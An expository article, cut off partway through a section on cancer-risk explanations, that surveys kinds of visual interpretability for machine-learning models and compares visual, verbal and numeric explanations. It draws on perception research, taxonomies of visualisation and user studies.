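# Visual interpretability of machine-learning models: its kinds, and how it compares with explanation in words and numbers

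## What visual interpretability is and the four kinds of it

Visual interpretability is the use of charts, heatmaps, maps and diagrams to help people understand a machine-learning model, its predictions or the process that produced it. The usual alternative is an explanation in prose, rules, a formula or a table of numbers. Engineers use visual explanations to find out where a model goes wrong. Doctors, loan officers and people affected by a model may want them to decide whether to trust a particular prediction.

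### Models, features and predictions

*The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes algorithms from models. An algorithm is a general method, such as logistic regression or a random forest, and a model is the result of running an algorithm on data to set the model's parameters. For example, a bank might train a model by running a random forest algorithm on its records of past loans. The bank then enters a new applicant's age, income and account balance, which are the model's features (input variables), and the model returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will repay.

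A glass-box model needs no separate explanation because a reader can take its structure as the explanation of its predictions. A small decision tree, for example, is a short series of questions about the features, and a loan officer can follow its branches to the decision. A large neural network is a black-box model. Anyone with the file can print its millions of weights, but they give no usable account of why one applicant got a loan and another didn't.

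The line between glass-box and black-box models is less sharp than the names suggest, because a glass-box model can become a black box when it is very large. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, point out that classification rules are considered easy to read, but ask how anyone could read a model made of thousands of them.

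Why not simply measure how often the model is right? Chatzimparmpas and colleagues put a version of that question to 27 people, nearly all with a computer-science education: would one well-designed performance metric be enough to judge a model? Most disagreed. (The questionnaire's title asked how visualization would help to enhance trust, so the respondents were hardly a neutral jury.)

### One refused loan, explained three ways

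Explanations of single predictions come in a few standard forms, which one example can illustrate. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine an automated system that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account.

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Suppose the average applicant has a predicted repayment probability of 0.70 and hers is 0.45. The attribution might be −0.22 for account balance, −0.05 for age and +0.02 for income, which add up to the difference of −0.25. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, produces attributions of this kind.

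A rule states a condition under which the model gives a particular answer. For this applicant, the rule could be to refuse if the balance is below $14,000 and the income is below $60,000.

A counterfactual describes a nearby case with the opposite outcome. In Günther and colleagues' example, the bank tells the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000 and apply again. Wachter and colleagues (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. They use the idea of the "closest possible world", the one with the smallest change that would have led to a different result. They add that the smallest change isn't always the most useful to know, and that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than one.

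The form of an explanation can affect both how easily people understand it and how accurately they decide. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan requests with various kinds of AI assistance. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the other forms, yet counterfactuals improved the accuracy of their decisions. Attributions, the form most research had focused on, did not improve accuracy more than the other kinds of assistance.

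A correct explanation can also mislead. The refused applicant may work out that she can save $5,000 a year and come back in two years with $14,000. She is then assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that a balance above $14,000 would do at least as well. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because it gives only one point on the approval side of the boundary between approvals and refusals. Günther and colleagues draw this boundary for a random forest, and it is ragged. In one direction, longer working hours turn an approval back into a refusal.

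A drawing of the boundary would spare her some of the guessing, but a flat drawing has only two axes, and most models have far more than two features. A common solution is a projection, which turns each data point's many features into a single position on a flat map.

### The four kinds

The division used here comes from *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020), which sorts visual work by what people use the pictures for. The chapter also claims that visual methods communicate faster and more attractively than non-visual ones.

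1. Showing an existing model. The plainest example is a diagram of a decision tree, with a box for each question and a branch for each answer.
2. Showing the process that searched for a model. Software can try out hundreds of pipelines (a pipeline is the full sequence of steps from data preparation to fitted model) and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a tree). A chart that plots the depth of every tree tried against its accuracy lets a user check where the software searched and where it never went.
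3. Finding new interpretations of a model by visual means. Here the picture is an instrument of investigation, and somebody learns from it what the model has picked up from its data.
4. Building new interpretable models by visual means. The chapter's example is a classifier for cancer data, where the drawing of the cases is itself the material from which the model comes.

A case from Krause and colleagues fits the search for new interpretations well. Their tool, Prospector, draws a curve of how predicted risk varies with one feature. To get the height of the curve at a value $v$ of feature $f$, the software sets that feature to $v$ for all $N$ patients in the data, leaves everything else about them alone, and averages the predictions:

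$$\mathrm{pdp}_f(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{pred}(x_i) \quad \text{with } x_{if} = v$$

The risk curve for blood glucose dipped at the average value, though one would expect risk to rise steadily with glucose. A histogram below the curve revealed the cause. It showed that most patients had exactly the average value, which is odd for a lab test, because the data preparation had filled in the average wherever glucose had not been measured. An average value therefore mostly meant that there was no measurement, and the dip in risk had nothing to do with blood sugar.

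Pure cases of building a model by visual means are rarer. *CUVE* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes an approach close to this called VLAIR. A person designs a chart for non-visual data, software draws that chart for every case, and the learning algorithm trains on the charts instead of the raw numbers. People can therefore see the same input the algorithm uses. VLAIR falls short of the fourth kind because seeing the input doesn't make it any easier to follow how the classifier processes it.

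Kovalerchuk and colleagues regard finding interpretations and building models as more rewarding than displaying a model or a search, but also as harder. The rewards are presumably greater because a diagram of a decision tree only presents what its makers already had in a more convenient form, while drawing the glucose curve gave its readers a fact that nobody had before. Discovery is harder because the drawing has to preserve a pattern when nobody knows in advance what it looks like. The chapter names loss of interpretable information, occlusion and clutter as the obstacles. A projection of thirty features onto two coordinates must discard some information, possibly what separates the sick from the healthy. A lossless display, from which a reader can recover every original feature value, avoids that, but it may contain so many overlapping lines that nobody can read it.

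A weakness of this division is that it classifies uses, and one chart can have several. A developer who puts the glucose curve on a slide is showing an existing model, and a colleague who notices the valley in the curve has found a new interpretation of that model. It is often impossible to say which kind a chart belongs to until someone has looked at it.

### Explained, explainable and quasi-explained

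Kovalerchuk and colleagues hold that a proper explanation of a model uses the terms of the field where the model is applied, such as banking terms for a bank or medical terms for a clinic. A model is explained when someone has given such an explanation, and explainable when one is possible, whether or not anyone has given it. A model is quasi-explained when there is an account of it in machine-learning terms foreign to the user's field. They think that these "quasi-explanations", which the chapter's title refers to, dominate the subject.

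In the example of the refused loan, "Your balance would need to be $14,000" is in the applicant's own language. She would only partly understand "Account balance: −0.22", because she knows what a balance is but not what 0.22 of a model's output amounts to.

The chapter's test case for pictures is a photograph of a boat from *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017). A neural network classifies the photograph as "boat". An attribution method then works out how much each pixel contributed, and software colours the photograph to make a heatmap, with the pixels that contributed most in red. Suppose the red lies along the mast. Someone who knows boats will say at once that the network recognised the boat by its mast, and will feel that the picture has explained something. Someone who has never come across a mast sees a red streak on a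 pole-like thing and learns neither what it is nor why it should indicate a boat. The viewer has to supply the word "mast" and the knowledge that boats have them, because the paper's description mentions only pixels with a high relevance score.

The disagreement extends to definitions. Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping into "a domain that the human can make sense of". They count images and text as such domains because people can view images and read text, but they exclude domains such as a list of undocumented input features. Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider this definition too broad, because a machine processes a picture of a ship as pixels, while a sailor thinks about the ship in terms of its masts and hull.

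The chapter is right about where the knowledge comes from, but its objection is weaker than it seems. Every explanation relies on something the listener already knows, and nearly all viewers know enough to understand photographs of everyday objects. The objection matters when viewers lack the knowledge they need, as when a patient looks at a heatmap over her own X-ray. Whether a prediction is "quasi-explained" therefore depends on the viewer as well as the model and the picture, so the same heatmap can explain a prediction to a sailor but not to someone else.

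A second gap remains even for the sailor. Red pixels on a mast could equally come from a network that has something like the concept of a mast or from one that responds to any thin vertical line against the sky. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for image models, describes the field as moving on from "Where does the model look?" to asking which concepts a model reasons with.

Viewers may also need to know how the picture was made. *Model Literacy* (2026) gives the example of a scatterplot whose coordinates come from a model, where users may have to understand how the model produces them before they can read the pattern correctly. This applies to projections, whose axes often have no meaning that a doctor or banker could name. Besides knowing the subject, as the mast test requires with boats, the viewer of a projection must know something about the method.

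### Other ways to divide the field

Krause and colleagues instead distinguish visualizations of a model's structure, which they call the white-box approach (their word for glass-box), from visualizations of its behaviour, meaning only how outputs respond to inputs. They subdivide the second kind by what the user varies: a whole case, such as a fictional patient assembled with sliders; one feature at a time, as in the glucose curve; or many features together, as in their display of hospital patients grouped by medication.

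This division raises the question of how much access to a model each kind of picture needs. Pictures of behaviour require only the ability to run the model, so they work for any model, however opaque. The paper therefore suggests that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be a false choice, because one can keep the accurate black box and study how it behaves. It supports this with two systems its authors built, which it describes as "initial anecdotal evidence". Heatmaps are hard to place in this division. One common method computes a heatmap by passing the output score backwards through every layer of the network, so it needs full access to the structure, but the finished picture shows the relation between input and output.

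Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, define seven places where one could attach a measuring device, or "listener": the input data, the training configuration, the model's structure, its learnable parameters, its transient state (the activations, or numbers its internal units output for a given input), its changes over time, and its output. Any visualization of a model can then be classified by which one or more of these places it shows.

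Classifying every chart makes it possible to count how often each kind appears. Across 128 papers and 331 figures, 93.8% of the papers visualized output results and 58.6% visualized input data, and the most common purpose was to evaluate performance. Visualizations of the inner mechanism were much rarer, although papers on structure and transient states drew more citations per year than expected for their number. The other two divisions could not have revealed this scarcity because they have no category for kinds of chart that few or no papers include.

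The percentages have limitations. People coded 46 of the papers and a language model coded the remaining 82. When tested against the human labels for listeners, the model reached an F1 score of 0.848, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their seven categories may be incomplete and are partly a matter of judgement. The papers they surveyed also come from a single family of visualization conferences and stop at 2024. The count therefore leaves out work from machine-learning conferences, where one would expect to find many of the pictures of internal mechanism.

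## Why a picture may explain a model better than words or numbers

In *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai argue that visual explanations communicate faster because people take in many parts of an image at once but read text, including formulas and algorithms, in sequence. They cite no evidence for this. Experiments on vision support the argument for some images and contradict it for others.

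### What people can see at once

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, timed six people as they looked for a target on cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In the easy condition, the target was any blue letter or any S, so its colour or shape alone identified it. In the hard condition, the target was a green T, which had the same colour as the Xs and the same shape as the brown Ts, so only the combination identified it.

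Each extra letter on the card added about 3 milliseconds to the search for a blue letter or an S, and about 29 milliseconds to the search for a green T. On the straight lines fitted to these times, both searches take a little under half a second with one letter on the card, but with 30 letters the easy search takes about 0.54 seconds and the hard one about 1.26. When there was no green T to find, each extra letter added about 67 milliseconds, a bit more than twice as much as when there was one. One would expect this if people check letters one by one, because on average they find a target halfway through, but they must check every letter to know there isn't one.

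Treisman and Gelade concluded that people register simple properties such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, but have to direct attention to each object in turn to combine them. The "features" in their paper's title are these properties, not the features of a model. Two participants practised for 13 blocks of trials, and every added letter still slowed them down. Treisman said in 1988 that the theory was too simple and wrong in some respects, but the experiment still shows that people don't take in every image in parallel.

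A chart of a model's predictions can require either kind of search. Suppose a scatterplot shows sick patients in red and healthy ones in blue, with triangles for those the model classified as sick and circles for those it classified as healthy. The sick patients stand out immediately, but a doctor has to hunt for the ones the model missed, which are red circles among red triangles and blue circles. If the designer gives the missed patients their own colour, they stand out too.

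A search can be slow even when a single property sets the target apart. When Treisman and Gelade asked people to find ellipses of a particular size among others of similar sizes, some searches took as long as three seconds. Tables can also allow fast search, since one red number among black ones stands out for the same reason as a blue letter on a card. And "in sequence" fits reading a proof better than using a table, where people can go straight to the row they need.

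### The same information with less work

A stronger argument for pictures is that they can make it easier for readers to draw inferences from what is on the page. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between displays. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if whatever a reader can infer quickly and easily from one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

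A table of coordinates and a plot of the same points contain the same information, but people readily recognise a smooth curve, a maximum or a sudden jump in the plot and not in the table. For example, the dip in the glucose curve that revealed the filled-in averages would also have been present in a column of predicted risks, but a reader would have had to compare each number with its neighbours to find it.

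Larkin and Simon's main example is a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and several ropes, where the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. They wrote the problem as a list of formal sentences and counted how many items a simple solver would have to check as it searched the list for the facts needed at each step. The total over seven steps was 138. In a diagram, the facts about a rope appear where the rope is drawn, and the next fact needed is usually in the same place or next to it, so the solver has almost nothing to search. Both versions involve the same physics and take the same seven steps to reach the answer, a ratio of five to one.

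A picture can also show things that a description leaves out. In geometry, for example, someone can write that a line crosses two parallel lines without mentioning the eight angles that result, but drawing the lines makes all eight visible.

A decision tree can also be easier to follow as a diagram than as a list of rules. Suppose a tree asks three questions about every loan applicant and has eight possible outcomes. The diagram contains seven questions, while the list has eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions in all, and repeats the opening question in every rule. A loan officer using the diagram can reach the decision by answering three questions, whereas with the list she may have to try several rules before she finds the one that fits. But if she then has to explain a refusal to the applicant, that rule is already in a form she can put in a letter.

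The figure of 138 is limited evidence about human readers. It is a count from a model of a solver with a crude search method, and nobody timed any readers. A person would probably sort the list or make notes. Larkin and Simon also assume that people make visual inferences from a diagram at "essentially zero cost". That assumption is too generous, because people needed 29 milliseconds per letter to find a green T, and searching a crowded chart will take longer.

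Larkin and Simon limit their claim, as the "sometimes" in the title suggests. A diagram saves search only if it groups the information that the reader needs to use together. It also helps only readers who know how to use it. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon argue that this is because students get nothing out of a diagram if they can't yet infer physical conclusions from it.

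### How accurately people read charts

Someone who has found the right part of a chart still has to judge the quantity it shows. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the ways of showing a quantity by how accurately people can read it, from best to worst:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that aren't aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
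4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They tested part of this ranking. In one experiment, people compared two marked parts of a bar chart, estimating what percentage the smaller was of the larger. When both parts started from the same baseline, people could compare the positions of their ends. When the parts were stacked on top of others, people had to compare lengths, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. In a second experiment, average errors with pie charts, where people had to judge angles, were nearly twice those with bar charts. The pie chart did better in only 3 of 40 comparisons.

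The lower places rest on older work about how people perceive magnitudes. According to one well-supported law, the perceived size $p$ of something depends on its actual size $a$ as

$$p = k\,a^{\alpha}$$

where $k$ is a constant. For lengths, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so a line twice as long looks about twice as long. For areas, it is usually smaller. If $\alpha$ were 0.7, a circle with four times the area of another would look only about 2.6 times as big.

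Common kinds of explanation fall in very different places in this ranking. A bar chart of feature attributions, with all bars starting from zero, uses position along a common scale. A heatmap uses colour, which is at the bottom. A viewer can easily find the reddest patch of a heatmap, but the ranking suggests that she will be poor at judging whether it counted twice or three times as much as a paler one.

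Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart experiment online, with 50 people judging each chart. The five types of judgment ranked in the same order of accuracy as in the original experiment, and people again judged position more accurately than length. In added tests with pie charts and circles, people judged angles no less accurately than lengths, and areas less accurately than angles.

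The ranking is less certain for other tasks. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman and Yang (2021) had people reproduce the values they had seen instead of estimating a ratio. The old ranking failed even with two marks, and the new one changed with four or eight. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested single marks without axes or gridlines. Length was among the most accurate ways to show a quantity but only moderately good at making an outlier stand out in a display shown for a tenth of a second. The reverse was true of area, though Lee and colleagues warn that other cues in their images may have helped. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) also objects to relying on averages and argues for studying how individual readers differ.

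So the ranking is a fair guide for comparing two quantities, as people do when they ask which feature counted more, but a poor guide to other uses. A developer who wants the worst errors to stand out may do well to draw them as large dots, even though readers couldn't judge the size of the errors precisely from them. The warning that hue is badly suited to ordered quantities has held up better than the rest. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) credits experiments of this type with showing it, even while calling for an end to them. This finding counts against rainbow-coloured heatmaps.

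Cleveland and McGill agree that tables would be better than charts if the only goal were to convey exact numbers. In 1991 Iris Vessey, a researcher in information systems, generalized this idea under the name "cognitive fit". She proposed that people do best when the display matches the task, with tables for looking up particular values and graphs for seeing relationships among values. In the loan example, an applicant who wants to know what balance she needs is better off with "$14,000" than with a curve that lets her estimate only that it is between $13,000 and $15,000. The curve is more useful to the bank's analyst, who wants to know whether approvals rise steadily with the balance.

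### Two classes that cross

Kovalerchuk and colleagues illustrate the value of looking at data with a plot of two classes that cross. A small invented data set makes it possible to check exactly what the picture adds. There are eight cases with two features, $x$ and $y$:

| Class | Cases $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 3), (4, 4) |
| B | (0, 4), (1, 3), (3, 1), (4, 0) |

Suppose that in two classes, A and B, the features $x$ and $y$ each take the values 0, 1, 3 and 4. Each feature then has a mean of 2 and a variance of $(4+1+1+4)/4 = 2.5$ in both classes, so a table of means and variances looks the same for A and B. On a plot, class A lies along a rising line and class B along a falling one. Together they form an X, and a reader can see that no single straight line separates the classes.

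A short proof confirms that no straight line can separate the two classes. The point (2, 2) is halfway between (0, 0) and (4, 4), so any line with all of class A on one side has (2, 2) on that side too. But (2, 2) is also halfway between (0, 4) and (4, 0), so it would have to be on class B's side as well. A straight line can classify at most six of the eight cases correctly, for instance by separating (0, 4) and (1, 3) from the rest.

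An analyst who skipped the plot and fitted a linear model by least squares would get a weight of exactly zero for both features. If she took the weights as her explanation, she would conclude that neither feature is related to the class, when the two together determine it.

Numbers can also reveal the pattern. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. But it is 0 across all eight cases, so the analyst has to think of calculating it separately for each class. With the plot, she doesn't need to guess beforehand what kind of pattern to look for.

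She does need the right plot. The two classes have identical histograms of $x$ and identical histograms of $y$. A curve of average predictions, like the one for glucose, would not show the pattern either. Even if a model has learned these classes perfectly, its predicted probability of class A averages 0.5 at every value of $x$ in the data, because half the cases have $y$ above 2 and half below. The curve is flat, so $x$ looks irrelevant. With thirty features there would be 435 pairs to plot, and a pattern that depended on three features at once might not appear in any of them.

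Words describe a pattern well once somebody has found it. The rule "a case belongs to class A if both features are below 2 or both are above 2" completely describes a model that classifies all eight cases correctly. The rule is shorter than the plot and easier to apply to a new case.

### Anscombe's quartet

Correlation rescued the analyst in the last example. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four data sets for which it doesn't. Heer and Bostock reproduce them in the slides for their paper. Sets A, B and C share the same values of $x$. The values of $y$ here are rounded to one decimal place:

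| $x$ (A, B, C) | $y$ (A) | $y$ (B) | $y$ (C) | $x$ (D) | $y$ (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 13 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 11 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 14 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 8 | 5.6 |
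| 7 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 6.9 |

In all four sets, $x$ has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 3.32, and $y$ has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.03. The best-fitting straight line is also the same, $y = 3 + 0.5x$, and accounts for about 67% of the variance in $y$ (a correlation of about 0.82).

The four sets look very different when plotted. In set A, the points are scattered loosely around the fitted line. Set B forms a smooth arch that peaks at about $x = 11$. In set C, ten points lie almost exactly on a flatter line, roughly $y = 4 + 0.35x$, and one point far above them pulls the fitted line up. In set D, ten of the eleven points have the same value of $x$, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh.

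A straight line is about the simplest glass-box model, and here four data sets that call for different decisions all give the same formula. The formula is a reasonable summary of set A. For set B it predicts a value of 10 at $x = 14$, where the true value is about 8, and it would be further off at larger values of $x$. Somebody should check the odd point in set C for an error. In set D, only one case gives any evidence about the slope. A reader could understand the formula perfectly and still not know which of these situations she was in.

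Other numbers could again expose the differences, such as the size of the largest error or the effect of leaving out each point in turn. A careful reader could also learn a lot from the table, especially after sorting it by $x$. The plot has such a large advantage over a few summary statistics because the two aren't informationally equivalent, since nobody can recover the eleven points from a mean and a correlation. Its advantage over the full table is the smaller one that Larkin and Simon describe, because the plot contains nothing extra but leaves the reader much less to do. This saves only a few minutes with eleven points, but hardly anybody would find the arch by reading a table of eleven thousand.

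### What the theory predicts

If these accounts are right, pictures should help most when people have to notice a shape, compare several quantities or spot a case that doesn't belong. A chart should show readers more quickly than a list that predicted risk dips in the middle, or that one feature counted for far more than the others. The advantage should grow with the number of values, at least until the chart becomes too crowded to read. It should shrink when readers have to find a combination of properties, such as red circles among red triangles and blue circles.

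Numbers should do better than pictures when people need an exact value, such as the balance that would have got the applicant her loan, and words should do better with conditions and reasons. Larkin and Simon note that sentences can preserve logical sequence, while they define a diagram as organising information by location. "Unless" and "because" are hard to draw without adding text. Decision-tree diagrams show conditions, but they use a written question in every box to do so.

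This division fits rather well with the example Kovalerchuk and colleagues use to show the power of pictures, an ancient drawing that proves Pythagoras' theorem, accompanied by the single word "see". A large square with sides of length $a+b$ contains four identical right-angled triangles with shorter sides $a$ and $b$, and the space left in the middle is a tilted square on their longest side, $c$. The chapter then adds a line of algebra to reach the theorem: the area of the large square minus the four triangles is $(a+b)^2 - 2ab = a^2 + b^2$, and the area that remains is $c^2$. The reader can see from the picture which areas to compare, and the algebra explains why the result holds for every right-angled triangle.

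The theory is less useful for judging the claim that visual explanations are more attractive. Search times and reading errors measure objective comprehension, or something close to it, but a reader can enjoy a heatmap and feel she understands the model without being able to predict what it will do next. Experiments that give people the same explanation of a model in words and in pictures can measure both attractiveness and comprehension.

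## Experiments that give the same explanation in words and in pictures

A fair comparison of words and pictures keeps the content of an explanation the same and changes only its form. The experimenter also has to choose which outcomes to measure. Suppose a bank explains the refused loan to half its loan officers in sentences and to the other half in a bar chart. The officers with the chart might answer more questions about the model correctly (objective comprehension). They might also say that they understand the model better (perceived understanding), like their version more (preference), finish sooner (speed), or be more willing to follow the model's advice (trust).

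An explanation can affect people's sense of understanding, their actual understanding and their trust differently. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and concluded that explanations make people feel they understand a model better but have mixed effects on whether they actually do. The review doesn't separate words from pictures, so it doesn't show which form is better. Trust can also fall as comprehension rises, a pattern that *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) describes for charts of biased models. A reader who sees the bias has good reason to trust the model less.

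### A Bayesian network about a beach

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, came close to a fair comparison of words and pictures. A Bayesian network is a model usually drawn as a diagram, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When a user enters observations, or "findings", the software calculates the probabilities of the other variables.

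One of their networks is about an invented skin condition, Dermascare. Visiting Podunk Beach or using Dunkalot Sunscreen may cause it. Dermascare may cause bruising and peeling, though peeling can also come from a genetic mutation. People who visit the beach may also put on the sunscreen or eat Jumbo's Ice Cream.

Even this small Bayesian network is hard to follow, although researchers usually count such networks as glass-box models. Given the other findings, learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. The direct arrow from sunscreen to Dermascare contributes −4 points, and the path through the beach contributes +32, because sunscreen use makes a beach visit 51 points more likely and a beach visit makes Dermascare more likely. A reader who only follows arrows forwards will miss this path, because its first step, from sunscreen to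 beach, runs against the arrow.

Peeling raises a different difficulty because it has two possible causes. Suppose that one person in ten has Dermascare, that one in ten independently has the mutation, and that people peel if they have either one and never otherwise. Then 19% of people peel, and about 53% of those (10/19) have Dermascare. But people with the mutation peel whether or not they have Dermascare, so for them peeling is no evidence of Dermascare, and the probability is still 10%. How strongly a finding supports an explanation therefore depends on what else the reader knows.

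Nyberg and colleagues explained such effects in both words and pictures, with "almost identical" information in each. In the verbal version, they wrote in a text box that sunscreen use makes a beach visit more likely, which "greatly increases" the probability of Dermascare, while the direct connection slightly reduces it. In the visual version, they coloured the arrows by the size and direction of their contribution, with dark green for a great increase, and faded the parts of the network that made little difference. Animations then showed the paths one at a time, in the same order as the text.

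The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups, which got the words (31 people), the pictures (31), both (30) or neither (32). All four groups also saw the plain network diagram with its probabilities and a scale matching colours to phrases. The experiment therefore compared adding words to a diagram with adding colour and animation to it, and no group got the words without the diagram.

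The researchers recruited 124 people from the UK online, most of whom had little or no experience of Bayesian networks. Participants had to get at least half the questions right in a tutorial to continue. They then answered 40 multiple-choice questions about the Podunk network and a similar one about rats, and earned 25p for each correct answer. To stop people from relying on common sense, the researchers made two versions of each network with different correct answers.

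Eleven "finding" questions were about how much an observation changed the probability of the outcome. Seven "common effect" questions were about how findings interacted, for example how much peeling would have counted if nobody had known about the mutation. Six "path" questions were about how much each route contributed. Three harder path questions required a further inference, such as what eating ice cream would imply about Dermascare. The other 13 were controls, which people could answer without an explanation.

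### What the groups got right

All three explanations improved scores on finding, common-effect and path questions. The average gain over the group given neither a verbal nor a visual explanation was 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, with one mark for a correct answer. The table gives the same results as odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct answer in one group divided by the odds in another.

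| Question type | Words vs neither | Pictures vs neither | Both vs neither | Words vs pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 1.79 (p = 0.165) |
| Common effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 1.45 (p = 0.736) |
| Path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.90 (p = 0.999) |

If someone with no explanation had a 30% chance of getting a particular finding question right, the ratios in the first row would imply a chance of about 81% with words, 71% with pictures and 85% with both. None of the explanations helped with the control questions, as expected. They also didn't help with the harder path questions, which Nyberg and colleagues attribute to the short training.

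None of the differences between words and pictures is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but that doesn't show that the two forms are equally good. For path questions, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 for the odds ratio, so words could have halved the odds of a correct answer or raised them by 60%. For finding questions, the interval before correction is about 1.1 to 3.0, which suggests some advantage for words.

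The test may have favoured words. The questions offered answers such as "greatly increases", which people with the verbal explanation could look for in the text box, while people with pictures had to find the right shade of green and translate it into words. The picture group also happened to have weaker spatial skills, averaging 0.43 on a paper-folding test compared with 0.54 in the word group, though adjusting for this didn't change the conclusions. Nyberg and colleagues therefore find it noteworthy that the picture group didn't do much worse.

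Words and pictures together did better than pictures alone on finding questions (odds ratio 2.40, p = 0.007) and better than words alone on path questions (odds ratio 2.19). The path result is less secure, because Nyberg and colleagues call it significant at the 5% level but their table of comparisons gives p = 0.075. If both results hold, they fit the theory that pictures are good for showing where things are and words for stating particular facts. For example, the phrase "moderately increases" states the size of an influence, while a coloured route through the network shows which way it travels.

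A small earlier study, *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), had similar results. A picture with simple, precise text seemed to help most participants make decisions, whereas longer text made it harder to take in information quickly.

### Other tests of comprehension

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, varied both the type of explanation (feature attribution, rule or counterfactual) and its form (bar graph or bulleted list). He asked 280 people to judge either a person's risk of obesity or a defendant's risk of reoffending, with a model's prediction to help them. Each task had one group for each combination of type and form and one group that got no explanation, which made 14 groups of 20 people.

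Participants then picked the features they thought the model had used. Delaunay scored their choices for precision (the share of chosen features that the explanation named) and recall (the share of named features that the participant chose). For example, if the explanation named two features and a participant picked three, including one of those two, the participant's precision was 1/3 and recall was 1/2.

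In both tasks, the type of explanation clearly affected precision, but whether it was presented in words or pictures had no detectable effect. In the obesity task, participants given rules had a median precision of 0.9, while those given counterfactuals scored about 0.3, much like those given no explanation. Part of that gap may come from the test, because participants had to say what the model had used, and a counterfactual shows only what would have to change to get a different prediction.

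In the obesity task, text helped people recall the important features better for attributions and rules, while graphs worked better for counterfactuals. This is nearly the opposite of common practice, which is to draw attributions as charts and write counterfactuals as sentences. The pattern didn't appear in the reoffending task, so it is a weak basis for changing that practice. Delaunay and his co-authors concluded in their 2025 paper that the type of explanation mainly affected comprehension, while graphical form affected people's confidence. Apparently, a chart can change how sure people feel without helping them name the important features.

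In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested ways of presenting whole models instead of single predictions. They compared decision-tree diagrams, written rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome for each. People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use. Accuracy and confidence fell as the models got larger.

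This result counts against the idea that a tree diagram is the natural way to show a set of decisions. It less clearly counts against pictures in general, because a decision table is a diagram by Larkin and Simon's definition. The table contains only words and numbers, but a reader finds the outcome by going to the right row or column.

### Feeling that one understands

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One of their invented patients, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%.

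One explanation method, Occlusion-1, resets a single feature to the value it has for a healthy 40-year-old and measures how much the predicted risk changes. For a patient $x$, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$e_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $f$ is the predicted risk and $x_{-i}$ is the same patient with feature $i$ reset. If Joyce had no difficulty swallowing, her risk would be 30.8 points lower, or about 1.1%. If she were 40, it would be 28.7 points lower. The six contributions in her explanation add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because her risk factors reinforce one another. Taking away any one of the four largest removes more than half of the danger.

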